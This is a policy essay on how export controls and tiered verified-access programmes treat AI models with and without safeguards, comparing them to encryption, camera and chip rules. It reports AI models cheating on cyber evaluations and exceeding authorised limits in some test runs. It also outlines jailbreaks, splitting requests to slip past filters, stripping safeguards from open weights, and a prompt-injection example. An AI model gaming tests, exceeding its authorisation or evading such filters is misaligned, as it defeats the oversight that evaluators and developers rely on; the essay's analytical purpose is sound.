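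The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked into this at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Commerce told GAO that the press release had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished rescinding it. GAO also found that the blanket policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

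In June 2026, the control list technically still had an entry that may well have covered the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick relied on other provisions and would have gained little from this one.

Commerce had meanwhile drafted a replacement. It sent the draft to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The draft reportedly covered chip exports, including the investments or security guarantees that foreign countries might have to offer in return for large orders.

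BIS removed entry 4E091 in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the entry among the deletions, along with the provision that extended it to models trained abroad. BIS released the text on 16 November, and the rule was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for 19 November. If publication went ahead on time, 4E091 was law for just over 22 months. In the new rule, BIS states that the January 2025 rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says the rescission largely formalises the existing position. Because the rule was not enforced, nobody had to defend a classification under 4E091, and its treatment of altered models remains untested.

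Nothing has replaced the control on weights. The new rule instead limits remote access to chips above a threshold equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA. Even this limit may exceed BIS's authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access.

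Unpublished weights now presumably fall into the residual class EAR99, unless another entry covers them. An American developer could therefore usually send them abroad without a licence, whether or not they have safeguards.

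## Encryption products, thermal cameras and slowed chips

BIS left safeguards out of its 2025 entry for model weights, but several other entries on the same control list account for limits that a manufacturer puts on its product. Manufacturers have long sold equipment with a function locked, slowed or tied to one machine. BIS then has to decide whether to classify the product as the customer receives it or as what the customer could turn it into. None of the entries below mentions AI models, so they offer only a comparison for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

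### Dormant encryption

ECCN 5A002 covers equipment that uses strong encryption to keep data confidential. For ciphers in which both sides share one key, "strong" means a key longer than 56 bits. Many products contain such encryption but have it switched off. For example, a company may sell the same network router at two prices, with the encryption in the cheaper version disabled until the customer buys a licence key.

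As of 12 August 2026, the entry in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition, covers a product if its encryption is usable, has already been activated, or "can be activated by any means other than secure 'cryptographic activation'". Under BIS's *Cryptographic Activation*, a mechanism counts as secure cryptographic activation only if the manufacturer built it and it is uniquely tied to a single unit or to a single customer, who may own many units. A digitally signed certificate or a licence key based on the serial number would qualify.

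If the cheap router's encryption needs a key that works only on that router, 5A002 does not cover the router until the customer enters the key. If the encryption is hidden in an undocumented menu, 5A002 covers the router from the start, even if the buyer never finds the menu. The same is true if a master password unlocks the encryption on every unit, because the password is not tied to one unit or customer. The manufacturer must give BIS the technical details on request, so that BIS can check whether the encryption works without activation.

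BIS lists the key separately, as a "cryptographic activation token", and controls it whether it is a device, software or technology. BIS's general rule on software keys doesn't cover keys that unlock dormant functions, but this entry covers them for encryption. An exporter may therefore need a licence for the key but not for the router.

The exception for locked encryption used to be a separate note. BIS moved it into the main definition after the 2016 changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of countries coordinates its export controls. BIS says the move did not change what the exception released from control.

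BIS also states that it controls encryption software for its "functional capacity", not for any information in it, and licenses it like equipment. This matters for AI because most writers on the subject lean towards classifying model weights as technology, which is a kind of information. The encryption entries show that BIS can classify code by what it does, and that approach makes it much easier to disregard a locked function.

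### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras form a picture from heat, which makes them useful to firefighters, building inspectors and soldiers. ECCN 6A003 covers many that anyone can buy. Examples in a US Department of Energy guide include a $1,499 handheld viewer and a $6,000 camera unit that takes 30 frames a second.

A camera with the same type of sensor falls outside that part of the entry if its maximum frame rate is 9 hertz (frames a second) or less. It then falls under a less restrictive entry, 6A993, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, according to Base's *ECCN 6A993*. Nine frames a second is enough for finding a draughty window but presumably rather poor for following a moving vehicle.

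The exception doesn't require the frame-rate limit to be hard to remove. BIS evidently knows that software can remove it, because another entry, 6D003.c, covers software designed to take such a camera past 9 hertz, under a licence requirement introduced in 2009. BIS thus classifies the slow camera as delivered and puts the stricter control on the unlocking software, but it would not treat an encryption product with an equally weak lock this way.

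Some exports of the slow camera still need a licence. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras* requires one if the exporter knows that the camera is for a military user outside a listed group of countries. An exporter would need a licence to supply the Peruvian army, for example, but not a building inspector in Lima. "Military" includes national police and government intelligence organisations. Exporters also need a licence for cameras meant to be built into certain military goods, except in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and BIS can impose a licence requirement on an individual exporter by notice.

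BIS requires a much stronger safeguard when the camera runs at full speed. A camera made for a passenger vehicle can fall outside the same part of 6A003 if the vehicle weighs less than 4,500 kilograms and the camera serves only to help the driver. The camera must work only in that vehicle or in an authorised test facility, and it must contain an active mechanism that stops it from functioning if removed. If BIS asks, the manufacturer must show how this mechanism works. The stricter requirement makes sense because, without the mechanism, a fast camera stolen from a car would still run at full speed, whereas a stolen slow camera would still be slow.

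For a different family of sensors, BIS accepts a camera with a device that reduces its sensitivity if the device is designed not to be removed and the camera stops working without it. It also accepts some cameras whose sensor permanently stops working when removed.

### Software limits and spare wiring

BIS takes a similar approach to frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors and are restricted because of their possible nuclear uses. ECCN 3A225 applies to those that run at 600 hertz or more and meet two other conditions. Under a note to the entry, exporters must consider both hardware and software constraints when working out what a unit can do. A unit whose electronics could reach 1,000 hertz but whose installed software stops at 500 therefore falls outside the entry. BIS does control software designed to release the higher frequency, much as it does for thermal cameras.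 For certain high-speed cameras, it also controls unlocking codes.

Underwater microphones are the clearest example of the opposite choice. The list covers strings of them towed behind a ship if they can work deeper than 35 metres or are "able to be modified" to do so. Under BIS's engineering definition, an array counts as modifiable if, for instance, it has more than 10% spare wiring or an adjustable device that limits its depth. The list covers such an array even if the buyer never modifies it.

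### The A800 and H800

Companies train AI models on many connected chips, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. When BIS created ECCN 3A090 in October 2022, the entry covered a fast chip only if its transfer rate was also at least 600 gigabytes a second, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* recounts. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that kept most of their computing power for AI but had links slow enough to fall below the limit.

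In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate test and kept the computing power test, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains. The main measure, "total processing performance", is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the threshold.

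BIS also added a second way for a chip to fall under the entry. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needs a licence if its "performance density", the score divided by its area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. A chip that just meets both thresholds has an area of about 270 square millimetres, and three of them together score 4,800. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes this addition as a way to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

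Officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Dropping the transfer-rate test would have been enough to capture any chip that scored 4,800 or more. Either way, the change did not depend on whether a Chinese buyer could speed the links up again, since a slowed chip could be too useful as sold even if its limit could not be removed.

By 2026 BIS also applied different review policies to chips that all need a licence. A rule published on 15 January moved some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 and have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the policy excludes restricted users and uses. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped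 US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau of half the quantity shipped to US customers.

The ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the score that brings a chip into the entry. BIS named Nvidia's H200, which is an older chip and not a slowed one, as an example that qualifies. The A800 and H800 would presumably qualify too, since neither is faster than the H200. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported in November that vetted Chinese-owned firms could receive the H200 and the weaker H20, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred. By then, Nvidia had stopped shipping even the licensed chips, without giving a reason.

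The table compares these treatments, taking each lock to work as intended.

| Product | Who can lift the limit | What BIS classifies | Where the stricter control falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption behind a secure key | The manufacturer, for one unit or customer | The product as delivered | The key, and the product once activated |
| Encryption behind a weak switch | The buyer | The product as it could become | The product from the start |
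| Thermal camera at 9 hertz or less | Anyone with suitable software | The product as delivered | The unlocking software and military sales |
| Car camera that disables itself | Nobody outside an authorised facility | The product as delivered | Cameras without the mechanism |
| Towed array with an adjustable depth limiter | The buyer | The product as it could become | The product from the start |
| Slowed AI chip | Irrelevant to the entry | The chip's theoretical peak performance | Any chip that still crosses a threshold |

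### A hosted model

Fable 5 looks much like the cheap router. Only Anthropic can switch off the classifiers, and it does so for customers it has chosen. Under the encryption rule's logic, Fable 5 is the product before activation, Mythos 5 is the product after activation, and Anthropic's grant of access is the key. Commerce could then have required a licence for Mythos 5 in June without restricting Fable 5.

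The phrase "any means other than" is difficult to apply to Fable 5. If a jailbreak counts as another means of activation, Fable 5 would be classed with Mythos 5 as soon as someone finds one. Sacks argued something close to this after Amazon's report, and the encryption rule's wording gives him some support. But the rule was written for a lock that is either open or shut. Once a customer gets past a router's lock, the encryption works every time, whereas someone who gets past Fable 5's filter may get only one answer and be blocked on the next attempt. BIS gives no failure rate at which an encryption lock stops being secure, but a regulator would need one to judge a filter that stops 99 attempts in 100.

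The camera rule is more lenient toward Fable 5. A regulator who followed it would classify the public version in the form it is delivered, even though people can sometimes get around its limits, and would restrict the means of doing so. This works tolerably for cameras because somebody has to write the unlocking software, but it would work badly for jailbreaks. A jailbreak can be a paragraph of text, and the export regulations mostly stop applying to it once somebody posts it publicly.

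The other half of the camera rule applies better to AI models. Commerce could leave Fable 5 open to the public and require a licence only where Anthropic knows that the user works for a foreign military. Users could still gain access by lying about their employer, as camera buyers can, so whether this is enough depends on how much harm they could do with the filtered version.

A regulator who is satisfied with the lock still has to look at what it leaves available, which was also the issue with the A800. For Fable 5, that includes the help Opus 4.8 gives with blocked cyber requests. Someone might also split a dangerous task into small questions, each harmless enough to pass the filter, much as a buyer might link small chips together. BIS could write a density threshold for chips because it can measure each one, but the combined effect of questions sent from several accounts is much harder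 to measure.

The limit on AI research skills in Mythos 5.2 is more like the slowed chip than the locked router, because Anthropic has no key that would remove it.

A hosted model is also harder to classify than a camera because it can change every day. An exporter classifies a camera when it ships, and if someone later writes software that removes the frame-rate limit, the cameras already abroad stay as they are. A newly found jailbreak may make a hosted model's classification wrong, and a new safety classifier may make it right again within a week. The same ability to change helps safety, since Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for all its users at once, while Nvidia could not have altered an A800 in a warehouse in Shenzhen.

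The developer also keeps control of the safeguards. A camera buyer can open the case and experiment indefinitely, while a Fable 5 user can only send requests to the developer, which may monitor them for suspicious activity. In that respect the hosted model is better protected than anything in the table. But the list entries were written for things that an exporter hands over. They can help a regulator decide whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same item, but not whether answering a foreigner's question exports either of them.

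BIS treats the car camera leniently because it stops working when someone removes it from the car, but a stolen copy of Fable 5's weights would still work without the classifiers. So a regulator could reasonably treat the weights, whichever name Anthropic sells them under, as a separate and more dangerous product than the filtered service. Lutnick's use of the word "Model" in June did not allow for that distinction.

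### A downloadable model

The comparison is less favourable to the developer when anyone can download the model. If a company publishes a model's weights together with a classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier. The model is then like the router with the hidden menu, and on the encryption rule's logic the dangerous function counts as present from the start.

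Refusal training is harder to remove than a separate filter, but no manufacturer holds a key to it, and nobody can cut the user off after ten failed attempts to remove it. The towed array seems the closest comparison. BIS disregards its depth limiter, even if the limiter works well, because the owner can adjust it.

BIS's definition of "able to be modified" also suggests how to write a rule for such models. Its threshold of more than 10% spare wiring is crude, but an inspector can check it by counting wires. For a model, a regulator could set an amount of money or computing power and disregard any safeguard that a competent engineer could remove with less. The regulator would have to revise the figure as removal methods improved, and someone would have to try removing the safeguards before release. A developer who had kept all the dangerous material out of training would have a stronger case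 for having the model judged as delivered, provided that users could not teach it the missing material with little money or computing power.

Strong encryption in ordinary consumer products can, however, escape 5A002 if, among other conditions, shops sell it without restriction and users cannot easily change how the encryption works. A popular open-weight model comes close to meeting the first condition because it is widely available, but it clearly fails the second because users can easily modify it. The broader exemption for published software and information has no such condition, so it can cover a model even if users can easily remove its safeguards.

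## Who may use the versions with fewer safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on servers they control, so they can decide which safeguards to lift for each customer. By autumn 2026, both were making these decisions through an application process with several levels of access.

### From Project Glasswing to an application form

Anthropic itself chose the first users of its Mythos models. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In early June, before the export orders, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

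Other security professionals could join the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which at first only reduced the cyber blocks on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes and opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants. Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
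|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
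| Reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

A freelance bug hunter with a paid subscription can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 by showing her passport and, if asked, taking a live selfie. In June, she would have needed to work for one of the roughly 200 firms in Glasswing.

Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, they need evidence that they do testing as a business. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they cannot do in the tier below.

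Applicants must also meet security conditions, because an approved account is valuable to anyone who steals it. Organisations must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. The two upper tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for much of this.

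### What each tier unlocks

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Anthropic measured the effect of the tiers on Opus 5.5, using ten simulated cyber operations with five attempts at each. For a customer outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. With no safeguards, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6%, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) treats as the result for Specialized Access.

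If two versions are the same product when customers can get the same things done with them, then on these tasks the Red Team version of Opus 5.5 is the same product as the version without safeguards, and the public version is a different one. Fifty attempts are too few to detect a small difference, because the margin of error on the 68% is about 13 percentage points either way. Red Team Access also still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, that these tasks may not have involved.

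The tier now matters more than the name of the model. A Red Team customer may develop exploits with Opus 5.5, while a Defense Access customer may not do so with the stronger Mythos 5.2. A rule that restricted "Mythos" would cover the Defense Access customer but not the Red Team customer. One company can have both tiers, because its administrator assigns them to particular workspaces or roles. An engineer could request the same exploit from the same model weights in two workspaces and be blocked in only one.

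Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose in every tier. The CVP also does not remove the biology safeguards. Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, members of that program use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, and the other safeguards stay on. IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only in September, but Anthropic now tells researchers they can apply.

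OpenAI also runs a biology programme. OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, authority to apply on behalf of their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission.

### Monitoring after approval

Anthropic keeps traffic on Mythos models for 30 days by default, and the CVP normally requires that people can review conversations that automated monitoring flags. Organisations that already had an exemption from retention may keep that exemption for internal work.

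A newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the records in the customer's own cloud. Automated monitoring still runs on them, but by default the customer's staff do any human review. This suits a bank that doesn't want its source code on Anthropic's servers. It is less reassuring if the bank's own testers misuse the model, since the bank would be investigating itself. Help Net Security reports that the system is in private beta with customers including Salesforce and Stripe.

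Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's customers use other companies' models, does not yet support the human review that the CVP requires. For now, only organisations with an exemption from retention can use the CVP there, so Anthropic admits the Bedrock customers it can monitor least.

### Claude Security

Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a code scanner, without applying to the CVP. It has run on a Mythos model since 21 August and now uses Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they can receive only a specific output, such as a patch.

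The customer selects code, and the product returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. She cannot ask it for an exploit. If she writes a fix in Claude Code, she uses the models her organisation already had. Security companies can seek approval for their own products on similar terms, but Anthropic isn't yet accepting products that let the customer prompt the model.

The reasoning is sound for outputs, but the input matters too. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, because a list of flaws in somebody else's code would help someone attack it, but its announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership. The additional danger is probably modest, because anyone has been able to use Fable, which has the same weights, to look for vulnerabilities in source code since September.

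### OpenAI's filtered and retrained versions

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that in April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI warned that the most permissive models might not be available with zero data retention, particularly through other companies' platforms, where it has less information about who is using them and why.

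*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes two ways OpenAI makes less restricted versions. It relaxes the classifiers for users with Trusted Access, and it offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it says is "primarily trained to be more permissive". In the paper's example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, or a filter flags the chat. With Trusted Access, the user gets the exploit, but when she asks the model to run it against a live website, it declines and offers a defensive check instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it out on a test server. OpenAI doesn't expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

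In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which it introduced with GPT-5.6-Cyber in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Defenders had been running into high refusal rates at several AI companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The tiers follow the division between filters and training. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes Blue as general-purpose models with safeguards tailored to defensive work, and Red as purpose-trained security models. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* goes further, describing Blue's outer cyber guardrails as removed, but says the model can still refuse some requests. Those refusals presumably come from its training.

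| Version | Date in 2026 | Weights compared with the public model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Retrained | Refuses less; analyses compiled programs |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | May | Apparently the same | Fewer classifier blocks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May | Retrained | Refuses less; little added ability |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | August | Apparently the same | Outer safeguards relaxed |
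| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | August | Retrained | Develops and validates exploits |
| GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red | November | Retrained | Stronger than GPT-6 Astra at most cyber tasks |

GPT-6 Astra, released to the public on 3 September, was the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company's safety policy calls Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for certain partners.

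OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, on 5 November. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Red customers received it first and that all approved Red customers would get it within weeks. It is the last of OpenAI's publicly known variants, and by early December no separate cyber version of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was known.

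With these models, it is harder to say whether two versions are the same product than it is with Fable and Mythos. GPT-5.5-Cyber has different weights from GPT-5.5 but, according to OpenAI, roughly the same knowledge. Judged only by weights, it would be a new product, while GPT-5.5 with relaxed classifiers would still be the old one. GPT-6 Cyber is easier to distinguish from the public model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra at most security work, including requests Astra is willing to answer, so removing every filter from Astra would not produce GPT-6 Cyber.

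GPT-6 Cyber has fewer safeguards, but it also stayed within its permitted limits more reliably than GPT-5.6-Cyber. In tests without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in actual use, it went beyond those limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Along with the training that made it better at breaking into computers, it seems to have been trained to stay inside the ones it was authorised to enter.

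If Commerce sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, naming only "GPT-6 Astra", OpenAI could plausibly argue that the order didn't cover GPT-6 Cyber, the more dangerous of the two, because it was a different model. Anthropic would have a much weaker argument if an order named Fable but not Mythos, because the two have identical weights. Separate weights also matter if a model is stolen. A thief who copied GPT-6 Cyber would have a model already trained to write exploits, while one who copied Astra would first have to get around its refusals.

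### The government's part

In June, only organisations on the Commerce Secretary's approved list could use Mythos 5. The government kept a smaller role after the export controls ended. It helps review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access, although existing Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for the models they already use. Anthropic has not said whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise.

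Officials have also influenced access to a model's ordinary version. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Because the request concerned the launch of the model itself, nobody had to decide whether its versions were one product. OpenAI has since revealed little about its dealings with the government. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government for GPT-6 Astra, but declined to explain what that was.

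unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that US public-sector security teams can now use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, if they pass the CVP's checks and meet further conditions. Approved customers there may use the model on data covered by US arms-export rules.

### Defenders outside the United States

The June order was aimed at foreign users, but everyone lost access to both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security practitioners thought the controls on foreign use of Fable were misguided.

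Foreign organisations waited longest for the less restricted version. On 1 September, two months after Commerce had lifted the licence requirement, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. It said it was coordinating with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible. Some of the organisations that had joined Glasswing in June were abroad, and they could not have the new version even though no formal export control on the model barred them from it.

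The CVP's published conditions do not require applicants to be American, and Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards as proof of identity. But according to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers the legal environment where an applicant works, the risk of diversion, and the risk that someone could compel an organisation to give up its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic might therefore refuse an honest security firm because the law in the firm's country requires it to help the intelligence service.

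Anthropic considers much the same things as an export official does, namely the destination, the recipient and the use. It is in effect running a small licensing system, but it does not publish a list of countries, so an allied government that wants its hospitals to have Mythos cannot look up whether they qualify.

The new checks would do little for foreign staff if Commerce issued another order against "foreign persons". When an organisation applies, Anthropic verifies the business and the person applying, but it does not appear to check the nationality of everyone who may share a Red Team grant, which can cover up to 75 people. Anthropic would know its customers far better than it did in June, but it might still have to shut out whole companies to exclude a few of their employees.

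### Who should choose

Companies can decide fast, and they know what they are deciding about. Anthropic built the filters, sees most of the traffic, and can withdraw access as soon as a customer misbehaves. Speed has real value here. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, each of them something an attacker might have found first. (The partners did the counting themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how many they have repaired.)

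Anthropic controls access to Mythos and also sells Claude Security, so a firm that wants to build a code scanner on Mythos needs permission from a potential competitor. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

A government has better information on some points, such as whether a respectable-looking consultancy is a front for a foreign spy agency. Its officials also answer to Congress and the courts, at least in principle. In June that accountability was weak, since Commerce gave no reasons and offered no hearing, and the one lawsuit ended before a ruling. Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because approving one spy would cause a scandal, while refusing fifty hospitals probably would not. Foreign defenders are in the worst position because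 they depend on a government they cannot vote out.

The alternative is to publish the criteria and admit whoever meets them. When OpenAI expanded Trusted Access in April, it argued for objective criteria, including strong identity checks, so that legitimate users of all sizes could qualify. Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access come fairly close to this, except that meeting them does not guarantee approval. That reservation is reasonable because a patient attacker could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. A gifted researcher who works alone, however, cannot get Red Team Access.

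Some researchers object to strict limits, whoever sets them. The Vanguard USA, relaying a TechCrunch report, says they complain that Daybreak Blue puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed and don't have to apply for access. This is a good argument for admitting defenders to the lower tiers quickly, but a weaker one for giving them access to the top tier, as long as the open-weight models are less capable than Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber.

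Published criteria seem best for the lower tiers, where there are many applicants and a mistake does less harm, while the state's information is most useful at the top tier. Anthropic's programme already divides the work roughly this way, but a rejected defender cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Hearing these appeals would be a sensible first job for that body.

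## Government tests of versions without safeguards

Government evaluators also use less restricted versions, but for a different reason than security firms do. They need to know what a model can do without safeguards, because that determines the harm if a filter fails or someone steals the weights. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a model could break into a hospital's network. If a filter blocks her first request, she still doesn't know whether the model could have done it.

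### What the testers receive

In the United States, CAISI does this work as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has also renegotiated the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Under the May agreements, developers may provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. In June, CAISI also checked a safeguard itself, Fable 5's revised filter.

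Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the science and technology ministry. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out the most they can do. As a "trusted testing partner", it can disable the developers' filters.

These two descriptions may refer to different versions. AISI describes switching off classifiers, which leaves the refusal training in the weights. "Reduced or removed safeguards" could also cover a helpful-only copy, which was never trained to refuse. Readers can't tell from the phrase "without safeguards" alone which version the evaluators tested.

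AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, so a developer can decline. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without giving AISI pre-release access for testing, although similar American organisations had it. ITPro could not establish why. AISI had the model by October, when it published results from testing it. The June export order could have legally barred British testers, because Lutnick's first letter covered any foreign person and, in the published quotations, made no exception for an allied government's safety researchers.

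### When a result on one version counts for the other

If two versions share weights, a capability result from the less restricted one sets a ceiling for the other. Whatever Mythos 5 fails to do with its cyber classifiers off, Fable 5 should also fail to do with them on, because a filter can only take help away. (The fallback to Opus 4.8 would break this rule only if Opus 4.8 were better than Mythos 5 at something.)

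The ceiling applies only to attackers who put in the same amount of effort as the tester. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so an attacker with ten times the tester's computing power might succeed where the test failed. The ceiling can also be too low if the tested version still refuses some tasks. If Mythos 5 refuses 2 of 50 tasks but could have completed both, someone who gets past both Fable 5's filter and its refusal training may beat Mythos 5's score. A helpful-only copy is a better test in that respect.

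Scores can also overstate a model's capability. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that comes across the answer in a log file gets the same score as one that broke into the system to find it.

A test of the public version, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on the underlying model's capabilities. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive cyber tests when it refused flagged requests, and an official who took that result as a measurement of the underlying model would have badly underestimated it.

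Results about refusals and misuse mostly don't carry over from one version to the other, because they measure the safeguards. Fable 5's filters flagged nearly every attempt to attack Chrome's JavaScript engine, but those filters are off in Mythos 5, so the result isn't evidence that Mythos 5 would block such attempts. A request for malware that succeeds on Mythos 5 might also fail on Fable 5. The exception is refusal training, which is in the shared weights, so if Mythos 5 itself refuses a request, Fable 5 probably will too. Evaluators still have to test the filters separately, on a version that has them. AISI also does this, and in February it described an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

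Results about the model's own conduct, meaning what it does on its own initiative while working on a task, are the hardest to transfer from one version to the other. Anthropic treats conduct as shared by both versions. Its system card for the June pair reports how well "Mythos 5 (and by extension Fable 5)" withstands attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, and it had the best result so far on one outside benchmark for prompt injection.

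That inference is sound when no classifier intervenes. For example, if a web page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's email, the same weights process it in both versions, and a filter for exploits or pathogens presumably wouldn't be triggered. The inference is weaker for long cyber tasks, because Fable 5 may switch to a different model partway through. It also doesn't account for Fable 5 having far more users.

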